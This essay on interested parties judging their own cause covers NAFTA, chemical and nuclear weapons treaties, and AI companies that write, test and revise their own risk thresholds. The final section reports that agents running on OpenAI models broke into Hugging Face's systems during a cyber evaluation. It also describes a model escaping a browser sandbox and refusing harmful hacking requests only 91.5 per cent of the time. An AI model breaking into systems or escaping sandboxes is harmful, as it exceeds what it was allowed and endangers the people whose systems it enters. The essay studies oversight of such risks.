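Pope & Talbot argued that the ministers had amended Article 1105 by inserting the word "customary" before "international law". Custom is only one source of international law, alongside treaties and general legal principles, so the insertion would narrow investors' rights. The arbitrators looked for evidence in the negotiating history. Canada's lawyer had told them in November 2000 that he could not find any. In April 2002, after another request, Canada produced about 1,500 pages containing more than forty drafts, none of which used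 "customary" to qualify "international law" in what became Article 1105. The arbitrators wrote that they would call the interpretation an amendment if they had to choose, but they decided that they did not have to and treated it as a valid interpretation.

The arbitrators next considered whether the interpretation applied to a finding they had already made. The company said that "shall be binding" referred only to the future. The arbitrators found this difficult, but concluded that the words were mandatory and that they had to reconsider their April 2001 finding.

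The tribunal applied the standard that Canada itself proposed, under which only "egregious" conduct broke the rule. It thought this standard was wrong, because customary law had developed since 1926 and states had by then signed more than 1,800 investment treaties. But the officials' conduct failed even Canada's test, because it "did shock and outrage the Tribunal", so the finding of breach stood under either reading. The tribunal awarded the company US$407,646 before interest, mostly for legal and accounting fees.

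The company won because the officials had behaved badly enough to breach the rule even as the Commission read it. The arbitrators said they could not have awarded damages otherwise. If the officials had been merely unfair, Canada might have escaped liability because of an interpretation it had helped write after losing.

The arbitrators were not ideal judges of the interpretation either, because it contradicted their own award. In September 2001, before the hearing, they had told the parties that the Commission's reading would produce an "absurd result". They had no financial stake in being right, so the problem was closer to prejudgment than to interest.

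### The governments' reply

The governments argued that the states that make a treaty keep the authority to decide what it means. Canada made this argument to the arbitrators in an October 2001 letter, which the United States later quoted in another case. Canada called the three NAFTA states the "guardians of the Treaty" and wrote that once they had issued an interpretation, "a tribunal must comply". It argued that their legislatures had approved this power when they ratified NAFTA, and that a tribunal that refused to comply would exceed its authority. Mexico and the United States agreed.

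Canada developed the argument in its *Third Submission of Canada Pursuant to NAFTA Article 1128* (February 2002), filed in a case against the United States. It called NAFTA "the creature of the States that are party to it". It claimed that the interpretation took away no rights because it set out what Article 1105 had always meant. Canada also argued that the governments had a long-term interest in making the treaty work that went beyond the merits of any one case, since each was the home state of investors as well as a defendant.

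Clodfelter and colleagues argued from the treaty's structure that if a tribunal could set aside the Commission's binding interpretations by calling them amendments, it would in effect overrule the Commission. The treaty provided for review of tribunals' awards but not of the Commission's decisions. They also accused the arbitrators of inconsistency for calling Article 1105 ambiguous to justify looking at the drafts, yet suggesting that its meaning was clear enough for the Commission's reading to count as an amendment.

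The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair, because the arbitrators thought the sentence was unclear about how fairness related to international law but clear in its use of the term "international law". The governments had better evidence on whether they had changed their position. Canada published a statement on the day NAFTA took effect in 1994 that Article 1105 provided a minimum standard based on customary international law, so it had not invented the narrow reading after losing the case.

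That evidence does not settle whether Canada could help impose the reading on a tribunal that was hearing a claim against it. A litigant may have honestly held the same opinion for years and still be the wrong person to decide the point. Canada's argument about long-term interests does not settle the question either. A government that expects both to sue and to be sued, or to have investors on both sides, has some reason to write a balanced rule, but that reason weakens once a particular claim is pending and the government knows which side it is on.

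### How later tribunals treated the interpretation

Later tribunals mostly accepted the governments' authority, as Kaufmann-Kohler recounts. In *Mondev* (2002), the arbitrators saw no difficulty in calling the text an interpretation, but did not explain why. The *ADF* tribunal (2003) declined to investigate the difference between interpreting and amending, reasoning that all three states were speaking through the Commission and that no source could be more authoritative on what they had meant. In 2010, the *Merrill & Ring* tribunal thought the text looked more like an amendment, but drew no legal conclusion from this.

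The governments could order tribunals to use customary law, but they had less success in controlling how tribunals applied it, because the tribunals still decided what it required. Most tribunals held that the customary minimum had evolved since *Neer* (1926). The *Glamis* tribunal (2009) returned to something close to the *Neer* test, but a year later the *Merrill & Ring* tribunal held that the minimum protected investors against conduct that offends a sense of fairness, equity and reasonableness. That is not far from the duty of fairness that the ministers had tried to limit.

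### Two hats and a cut-off date

Kaufmann-Kohler asks whether the Commission's power helped or harmed the rule of law, by which she means government by predictable rules. She argues that the existence of the power, as distinct from its use, makes the law more predictable, because an interpretation binds every later tribunal, while one tribunal's reading binds only the parties before it.

She judges the use of the power by three standards: the law must be clear, it must apply only to future conduct, and impartial adjudicators must apply it consistently. Under the first standard, an interpretation should not itself need interpreting. Later disagreements about the customary minimum suggest that the 2001 interpretation did not meet this standard.

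Under the second, she considers whether the ministers had interpreted the treaty or amended it. She finds this distinction less useful than it appears, partly because it is often hard to draw. International law also generally lets states amend a treaty by any method they all agree on, so an amendment issued through the Commission might still bind a tribunal. But if the text created a new rule, a tribunal should not apply it to earlier conduct. A true interpretation avoids this objection because it only explains what the rule already was.

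Her third standard matters most for the maxim, because even a true interpretation can fail it. The respondent state wears "two hats", as a litigant and as a member of the Commission. If it helps write an interpretation that wins it the case, she thinks it has judged its own cause. The investor may also have had no chance to respond to the interpretation.

She proposes reading a time limit into Article 1131(2), so that an interpretation binds a tribunal only if it was issued before the arbitration began. The article contains no such limit, but she points out that NAFTA guaranteed investors due process before an impartial tribunal and required tribunals to apply international law, which includes due process. She thinks a tribunal should disregard an interpretation that is issued during a case and would influence its outcome.

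A cut-off date would prevent the governments from correcting a tribunal's mistake in the case where it was made. They might have to pay an award based on a reading that none of them had accepted, and investors could file early to lock in a reading they liked. These drawbacks seem acceptable, since the governments could still protect themselves in every later case. A cut-off date would also leave the governments able to issue interpretations, whereas recusal would have prevented this in 2001. All three Commission members were defending claims that year, so if each had abstained, nobody could have issued one.

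### When a new rule decides an old case

The interpretation was a rule by the usual test for telling rules from rulings, because it covered every present and future investor under the treaty and contained no facts about Pope & Talbot. Yet it could have decided the company's case because of its timing, its known target, its retroactive application and the lack of a hearing.

The ministers acted after the arbitrators had found a breach but before they had set the damages. If the ministers had issued the same text in 1994, no one could have accused Canada of rewriting the rule to escape a finding against it. Timing cannot be the only test, though, because investors sued under Article 1105 so often that almost any interpretation of it would have been issued during someone's case.

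The governments also knew whose award they were responding to. Legislators often change a law because they dislike a judgment, which is usually acceptable if the new law governs only later cases. But they cannot then claim in their defense that they did not know whom the rule would affect.

The interpretation did not mention pending cases. It was applied to past conduct because Canada asked the arbitrators to do so and they agreed. This retroactive effect was probably the most damaging feature, since without it the interpretation could not have affected Pope & Talbot's claim.

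Finally, the company had no hearing before the ministers. Critics cited by Kaufmann-Kohler complained that the Commission had consulted no one and had not warned investors with pending claims. The taxpayers in the second Denver case had no hearing either, but they could at least vote. Pope & Talbot could have complained to Washington, but the US government was itself defending three claims. The company did get to argue before the arbitrators about what effect the interpretation should have, but this protection was limited once they had decided that the interpretation bound them.

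States in an AI regime could do something similar. Suppose evaluators find that Heron adds 22 points with its refusals switched off. Before anyone rules on compliance, the member states announce that their limit of 20 points always referred to models with refusals on. Heron adds only 12 points with refusals on, so the announcement clears it as effectively as a favourable ruling would, even though it applies to every model. A company that revises its own threshold after seeing its model's score creates the same problem. The people Heron might harm could be worse off than Pope & Talbot, because they might have no tribunal in which to object.

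A ban on retroactive rules would not prevent this, because Heron's release is still in the future. A cut-off like Kaufmann-Kohler's would prevent it if new readings applied only to models whose evaluation had not yet begun. The cut-off would need an exception for tests that reveal an unforeseen danger, because the states may then have good reason to tighten the limit at once. But rival governments could misuse that exception to block a competitor's model, so the developer should have a chance to answer the evidence, before the change if possible and soon afterwards if not.

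## Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties: who sets the categories and who decides on violations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids every member to have chemical weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire any. Under both treaties, states with a great deal at stake helped set the categories and sit on the councils that decide whether a state has broken the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the accuser and the accused from one decision, but that decision is made before any inspector reaches the site.

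### Adding Novichok to the schedules

The Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts if someone makes or keeps it for a use that the Convention does not permit. Its Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers substances such as sarin that have little peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.

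*Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out how a schedule can be changed. Any member may propose a change. The Director-General, who runs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then has 60 days to work out its consequences. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, recommends adopting or rejecting it. If the Council favours adoption, the change passes unless a member objects within 90 days. An objection sends the question to the Conference, where all 193 members sit (OPCW paper reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025). They try to reach consensus and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. No step excludes a state because it has an interest in the result.

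The members first used this procedure to change the schedules after an attempted murder in the English city of Salisbury. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed and the schedules did not list. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*. Russia proposed its own list, which included carbamates, a chemically different kind of nerve agent. The Conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). China Daily quoted the OPCW's head as saying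 that the Annex had never changed before.

All four governments that made proposals had a stake in the outcome. Russia was accused of using a Novichok, and the other three had publicly sided with its accuser. A court would have had to replace all four if they had been its judges.

The Conference's new entries added duties for all members to declare and limit certain chemicals, beginning months later. Unlike a court, the Conference was not deciding who had poisoned the Skripals. Russia's guilt or innocence did not depend on the entries, because using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the definition based on purpose. Canada's part in the NAFTA interpretation was much more troubling, because the new reading could have cancelled a finding already made against Canada.

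The drafters were more careful with the rules on investigating suspected violations. Article XV does not let members use the short procedure to change the detailed rules for challenge inspections, which one state demands of another. Changing those rules requires a formal amendment, which fails if a single state votes against it. A government that expects an inspection therefore cannot gather a friendly majority and rewrite the rules first. However, members can hardly correct the rules even when almost all of them want to.

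### Who may stop an inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must give inspectors enough access to settle the concern. The Director-General can give the state as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

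The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, a three-quarter majority of all its members decides that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. Under Article IX(17), neither the requesting nor the inspected state "shall participate in such a decision".

Stopping an inspection takes the votes of 31 of the Council's 41 members. If both states involved have seats, they cannot vote, so all 31 votes must come from the other 39 members. Excluding them makes an inspection slightly harder to block, but it cannot cause a harmful deadlock, because the inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. This avoids the League's difficulty over Mosul, where deadlock would have favoured the country already in possession.

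The later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has the opposite default. At least 30 of the 51 members of its council would have to approve an inspection, so 22 members could block one by voting no or abstaining. The default probably matters more than whether the accused can vote, because one vote would rarely stop an inspection under the chemical rule, and a government with enough allies on the council could avoid one under the nuclear-test rule even without a vote of its own.

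The exclusion does not clearly continue after the inspection. The Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether anyone broke the Convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If it did, it may have to pay some of the costs. Both states have "the right to participate in the review process". This might mean only a right to be heard, which a state without a Council seat would need. But Article IX does not tell either state to abstain from voting, and its drafters could have excluded them here as they did seven paragraphs earlier.

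So the Convention is stricter about interested states when deciding whether to inspect than when judging what the inspectors found. It is practical to hear the accused state at the later stage, since it may have an innocent explanation for a chemical on its territory, but that does not require giving it a vote. The drafters could have let the accusing and accused states argue their cases and left the decision to the rest of the Council, which is how most courts would treat them.

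No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The coalition launched airstrikes a week after the attack instead.

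The procedure that comes closest to the rule against judging one's own case has never been tested on a real accusation. Governments may fear that an inspection will reveal their intelligence sources or provoke a demand in return. They may also worry that inspectors will arrive too late and that a clean report will look like an acquittal.

In 2018 a majority of the Conference voted, over Russia's opposition, to let OPCW staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021, after the staff had blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote. The suspension was a penalty for violations already found, and it did not establish that an accused state must abstain while its case is under way.

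### A definition that only five states could meet

Article IX(3) of the NPT defines the treaty's most important category, the nuclear-weapon state, as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after that date. Everyone at the negotiations therefore knew which five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. No other country could qualify later.

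The NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state is general in form because it names no country, but replacing it with a list of five countries would not have changed any state's rights. General rules are easier to trust when it is uncertain who will benefit, and this definition lacked that uncertainty. The duty not to acquire nuclear weapons is more like an ordinary rule, since it binds every other state that joins, including states that did not exist in 1968. The NPT therefore combines a general prohibition with an exemption for a closed group.

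Domestic lawmakers also write exemptions of this kind. In 1972 New Orleans banned pushcart food sellers from its French Quarter but exempted anyone who had traded there for at least eight years before 1 January 1972. Only two sellers qualified. A competitor who had traded for two years sued, and lost in the US Supreme Court in *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976). The justices accepted that the city could remove pushcarts gradually, and that newer sellers had relied less on being allowed to stay.

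A similar argument helps explain the nuclear date. The five states already had weapons, and none would have signed a treaty that required it to give them up at once. Setting the date in the past also meant that no other country could become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by testing a bomb. An open category would have rewarded the conduct the treaty was meant to prevent, and India, which first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, would have qualified.

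The comparison fails because some of the states that benefit from the NPT's exemption helped to write it. The pushcart sellers did not sit on the city council, whereas American and Soviet negotiators drafted most of the NPT, and Britain also took part in the negotiations. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992 and did not help to write it. The need for a fixed date also does not explain why the exemption has no end, because the negotiators could have kept the date and given the five states a deadline for disarming. They set no deadline, and under Article VIII each nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the treaty can veto any amendment.

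AI rules could easily contain a similar date. Suppose the states regulating Heron exempted every model released before last January. Using a past date would have the benefit that companies could not rush out a dangerous model to qualify. But if only two companies had released models that powerful, the exemption would benefit only them, however general its wording. One would want to know whether their governments had proposed it and when it would expire.

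### Whether consent answers the objection

India objected to the inequality before the treaty existed. At the disarmament talks in Geneva in the 1960s, its delegates argued that a fair agreement would have to stop the nuclear powers from building up their arsenals as well as stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1965 India and seven other non-aligned states sponsored a General Assembly resolution calling for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between the two groups. India thought the final text did not provide one and has never signed the treaty. After India's nuclear tests of 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

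Other governments had similar complaints. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the treaty when the General Assembly endorsed it in 1968, and 21 states abstained, among them India, Brazil and France. Even China, which the definition favoured, denounced the treaty as a Soviet-American scheme to keep a monopoly.

Defenders of the NPT reply that no state had to join. Those that gave up the bomb by joining gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either, which for many countries was worth more than a bomb of their own. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and in Article VI all the parties promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. A state may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. About 190 states have accepted these terms.

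India could refuse the NPT, and the treaty does not bind it, which is a strong reply to the charge that the five powers legislated for the rest of the world. India had no such choice over the Security Council's Resolution 1540. Refusing the NPT still had consequences. After India's 1974 test, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted the sale of nuclear technology to countries that would not accept full inspections. These restrictions limited India's nuclear trade until 2008, when the group made an exception for it. The exception gave India much of the trade it wanted without changing its legal category, so working around the treaty's closed definition of a nuclear-weapon state proved easier than amending it.

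The reply is weaker on whether the five states have met their own obligation under Article VI to negotiate in good faith. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in the non-nuclear members, but no similar body checks compliance with Article VI. The five states judge their own compliance, and the article sets no date by which they must finish negotiating.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sought an outside ruling in 2014 by bringing cases against the nuclear-armed states in the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other states had not accepted the Court's authority to hear them. In the British case, the judges divided eight to eight in 2016, and the Court's French president used his casting vote to dismiss it. The judges who voted for dismissal found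 that there had been no legal dispute between the two countries when the case began, and they included the judges from all five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Judges sit as individuals, and these may have been right about the law, but the vote did little to reassure critics who thought the nuclear powers answered to no one.

Consent given in 1968 has also become less informative with time. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the parties had to decide how long to extend it. That decision gave non-nuclear states leverage. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, and now their only way to withdraw consent is to leave, which would alarm their neighbours and perhaps expose them to sanctions.

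Consent justifies an unequal rule better than it justifies an interested judge. A government that joined the NPT could read the definition and see what inequality it was accepting. A government that agrees to let a rival judge its future conduct accepts decisions it cannot yet see. Consent also answers only the fairness argument for the maxim. It does not make interested rule-makers more accurate, and it does not cover people in countries that never joined, who would share the consequences of a nuclear war.

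### Euratom and self-inspection

Several European states wanted their own inspectors. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany had founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which began work in 1958 and checked that its members did not divert nuclear material from its declared use. Krige (2015), in *Euratom and the IAEA*, describes this as a right of "self-inspection" that burdened the IAEA for many years. In June 1958 Bernard Baruch, who had presented the first American plan for international control of atomic energy, wrote to President Eisenhower seeking reassurance that Euratom would not be inspecting itself.

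The argument became urgent during the NPT negotiations, because all the Euratom countries except France would be non-nuclear members and need inspections. They wanted to keep Euratom's system, arguing that it already worked and that a second set of inspectors would add expense and might pick up commercial secrets. The Soviet Union replied that a group of Western allies would be inspecting itself. It was particularly concerned about West Germany, the country it most wanted to keep from getting the bomb.

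Whether this was self-inspection depends on whether one considers the members' separate interests or their shared ones. The inspectors worked for Euratom, not for the government whose plants they visited, and France and the Netherlands had reason to watch Germany closely because it had occupied them within living memory. This made Euratom better than a national inspectorate. But its members also shared a nuclear industry and, apart from some disagreements with France, a military alliance. A Soviet official could reasonably suspect that they would settle an embarrassing discovery quietly.

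The negotiators could not agree whether to mention Euratom in the treaty. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1967 left the article on inspections blank. The final text requires non-nuclear members to make agreements with the IAEA but lets them do so "either individually or together with other States". This wording allowed Euratom to negotiate for its members but did not settle how much of the inspection work it could keep.

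The five Euratom countries then refused to ratify the treaty until they had acceptable terms. They signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1973, and it took effect in 1977. Euratom continued to keep accounts of nuclear material and to inspect its members' plants. The IAEA had to take account of how well Euratom's system worked, but it would verify Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations. Japan, which had no regional organisation to inspect it, insisted on treatment as favourable as Euratom's before it ratified.

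Both sides could claim success, because Euratom avoided a wholly separate inspection system and the IAEA did not have to take Euratom's word for anything. The agreement accepts that a body with a stake in the result may produce evidence, provided that one with less at stake can check it and reach its own conclusion. Independent measurements mattered because an IAEA inspector who only read Euratom's records would add little. Likewise, a government institute that tested Heron could supply useful evidence about it, as long as outside evaluators could rerun some of the tests.

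### Voting on one's own violation

The IAEA's Board of Governors judges nuclear violations. Inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must tell the state to correct the breach and must report it to the UN Security Council. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board chooses 13 of the Board's 35 members, mostly the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. The Executive Council that oversees the chemical weapons treaty also has seats for countries with large chemical industries. Both bodies thus gain expertise by including states with large interests.

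Under the Statute, each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. The Statute does not require a member to abstain when the Board considers that member's own conduct, as a 1991 case illustrates. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had run a secret programme to enrich uranium. The five nuclear-weapon states jointly submitted a draft resolution, the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). It found, based on the Director General's report, that Iraq had broken its inspection agreement.

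The Board adopted the finding on 18 July by 29 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to a letter from Director General Hans Blix reprinted in the United Nations' *Nota del Secretario General* (1991). Blix did not name the country that voted against, but it was almost certainly Iraq, which had a seat on the Board that year. When all the IAEA's members voted on a similar resolution in September, the IAEA's roll-call recorded 71 votes in favour, 7 abstentions and one vote against, from Iraq.

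Iraq also argued its case from its seat on the Board. According to the IAEA's record, the Board debated newly discovered violations at a meeting on 12 September, including Iraq's secret production of three grams of plutonium. Iraq had called the amount insignificant. The German governor replied that the IAEA might have exempted such a small amount if Iraq had declared it, but that Iraq had concealed it. The chairman proposed a summary that took note of Iraq's "further non-compliance", and the Iraqi governor objected to the phrase. The chairman promised to record his objections and said he would treat the summary as approved "in the absence of any objection".

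Iraq's vote did little harm. One vote in 35 cannot by itself block a simple majority, unlike a permanent member's veto in the Security Council, and the inspectors had gathered the evidence before any government voted. Iraq's seat also gave it a full opportunity to reply. But in a closer case the accused state's vote could decide the result, and the Statute has no provision to prevent that.

More recently, Russia has voted on its own conduct. In March 2022 the Board voted 26 to 2 to deplore Russia's seizure of nuclear sites in Ukraine, with Russia and China voting against, according to the Polish government (2022). The resolution condemned a named state's actions but did not find that Russia had broken an inspection agreement. Ukraine also had a seat for a later vote on the occupied Zaporizhzhia power plant, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised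 by Russia*. Letting both sides vote satisfies Hobbes's fairness argument better than letting only one vote, but it makes neither more impartial.

A state's accusers and their friends may have as strong an interest in the verdict as the state itself. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The agency's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists India among those in favour. Two months earlier, India and the United States had agreed to seek an end to the restrictions on India's nuclear trade. Critics in India accused their government of voting to protect that deal.

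The Board reported Iran to the Security Council again in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The United States, which had joined Israel's strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, was one of the four states that introduced the resolution. Excluding only the accused state from such votes would remove the most obvious conflict of interest but still let its adversaries vote. Munir Bey made this complaint about the League Council in 1925.

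One member could not vote on Iran because it had fallen behind on its payments to the IAEA, according to UNB's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to Security Council*. Under the Statute, a member loses its vote once it owes two years' contributions. A member that persistently breaks its inspection agreement can also lose its rights, but only if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of the General Conference agree. Until then, a state accused of hiding a weapons programme can vote on the accusation.

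## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies that write, test and revise their own risk thresholds

A state that votes on its own conduct at the IAEA casts one of 35 votes, but OpenAI and Anthropic can each decide alone. Each company sets the risk thresholds for its own models, designs many of the tests, judges the results and chooses the consequences. Both have revised their policies since first publishing them.

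### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made voluntary promises at an international summit in Seoul. The text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to assess whether its models had breached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

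The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" does not specify who decides, but the rest of the text leaves that decision to the companies. They may continue with a model only "if they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold. Outsiders have a smaller role. A company should define its thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It should also explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public help to assess its models and its adherence to its own framework, so it could meet this commitment by stating that they do not help at all.

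The government of the country where a company has its headquarters can bring knowledge and authority that the company lacks, but it may also want the company to beat its foreign rivals. The companies did not promise to consult those rivals or people in other countries who might be harmed, and being consulted does not give anyone a vote.

The commitments do make it easier for outsiders to monitor how companies judge themselves. Under them, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them, and a company that changes its approach should publish its reasons. An outsider who disagreed with a company's ruling would at least know which standard the company claimed to have applied.

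### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The highest threshold for hacking ability is called Critical. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definition from the April 2025 version. A model is Critical if it can find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

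OpenAI wrote this threshold more than a year before any of its models met it, so it could not easily have shaped the wording around a particular product. Lawmakers with a stake in a law are easier to trust when they similarly don't know how it will affect them. But the threshold covers only OpenAI, which wrote it without the check that a legislator writing a debt law faces from colleagues who owe money.

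On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then unreleased, was Critical. It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the tests.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got V8 to run code of its choosing far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI reported results for Astra with the access it plans to give security specialists, not with the ordinary public settings. This is like testing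 Heron with its refusals switched off, and it makes a finding against the company more likely.

Experts then led tests against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

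OpenAI concluded that "all together" this evidence met the definition. That took some judgment, because the definition requires success against "many" critical systems and the expert tests that OpenAI described involved two. A company determined to avoid the finding could have argued that two is not many, and no outside body could have overruled it.

In the same post, OpenAI decided that it could release Astra because it judged that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", as its framework requires. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. Everyone else would get a more restricted version, though Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful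 cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company would not give a date.

A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means that Astra did not refuse about one harmful request in twelve. OpenAI has other layers of protection meant to catch these, including automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. Whether the layers together are good enough depends on what "sufficiently" means, and the published standard does not define it with a number. This standard leaves more room for self-interest than the Critical threshold, which gets more attention, because the standard is vaguer and determines whether the model goes on sale. The threshold determines only whether the company needs stronger safeguards.

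OpenAI held several roles at once, like the censors who jailed Bonham. It wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests, ruled on the results and then approved its own release. The censors were punishing someone else, whereas OpenAI was tempted to be too easy on itself, and the people who would suffer from that had no part in its decisions.

### When a company rules against itself

The Astra finding is also evidence that a company that judges itself can act against its immediate interest. The finding and the events around it delayed OpenAI's work. During an earlier cyber evaluation, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. It also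 warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Anterola and colleagues report an earlier case in which OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, though the company said it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic made a similar precautionary finding about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

These decisions count against a crude version of the accuracy argument, in which a party with a stake always rules for itself. They are weaker evidence about how often self-judging goes wrong. When a company wrongly decides that a model is below a threshold, its announcement looks the same as a correct one, and outsiders will discover the mistake only if they can run their own tests or if somebody gets hurt. A company also has some reasons to be strict. A serious attack carried out with Astra would be a disaster for OpenAI,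 and calling a model critically capable is fairly good advertising. Perhaps the company judged correctly because its long-term interest happened to match the public's. If so, we would still need to know what it does when those interests diverge.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind.

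Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main reason was that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

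People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change written in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the defence concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed itself not to change course later. A critic replying to the post on the discussion site LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company in this way.

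Both accounts can be accurate, because the policy was both a rule for future models and a promise that gave other people a reason to trust Anthropic. Anthropic could repeal the rule, much as Congress can repeal a statute, but in doing so it also released itself from the promise. The argument about competitors is serious, and a neutral body might have accepted it. But it is also the argument one would expect from a company that wanted to keep building, and Anthropic did not need anyone else to agree with it.

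The same revision, version 3.0, removed hacking from the policy's list of dangerous capabilities. Anterola and colleagues found that in the previous version, 2.2, the company had written that advanced hacking ability could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was "not clear at present". Version 3.0 did not settle that question, though the company continued to test for the ability.

Six weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and it completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, completed it in two of ten. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its framework required. Although Mythos Preview did better on the test, Anthropic's policy required no safeguards for its hacking ability, because the policy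 had no threshold for that ability. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, and there is no evidence that it removed the category with this model in mind.

Anthropic's handling of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is more troubling. The threshold concerns models that would "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. In April 2026 the company assessed Claude Opus 4.7 against it. Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic acknowledged that, taken "at face value", the wording meant Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help. Anthropic called this a "very literal reading" that did not match the risks the policy was about, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It added that it would probably change the wording. The next version of the policy that Anthropic lists after April took effect on 26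 May and revised this threshold.

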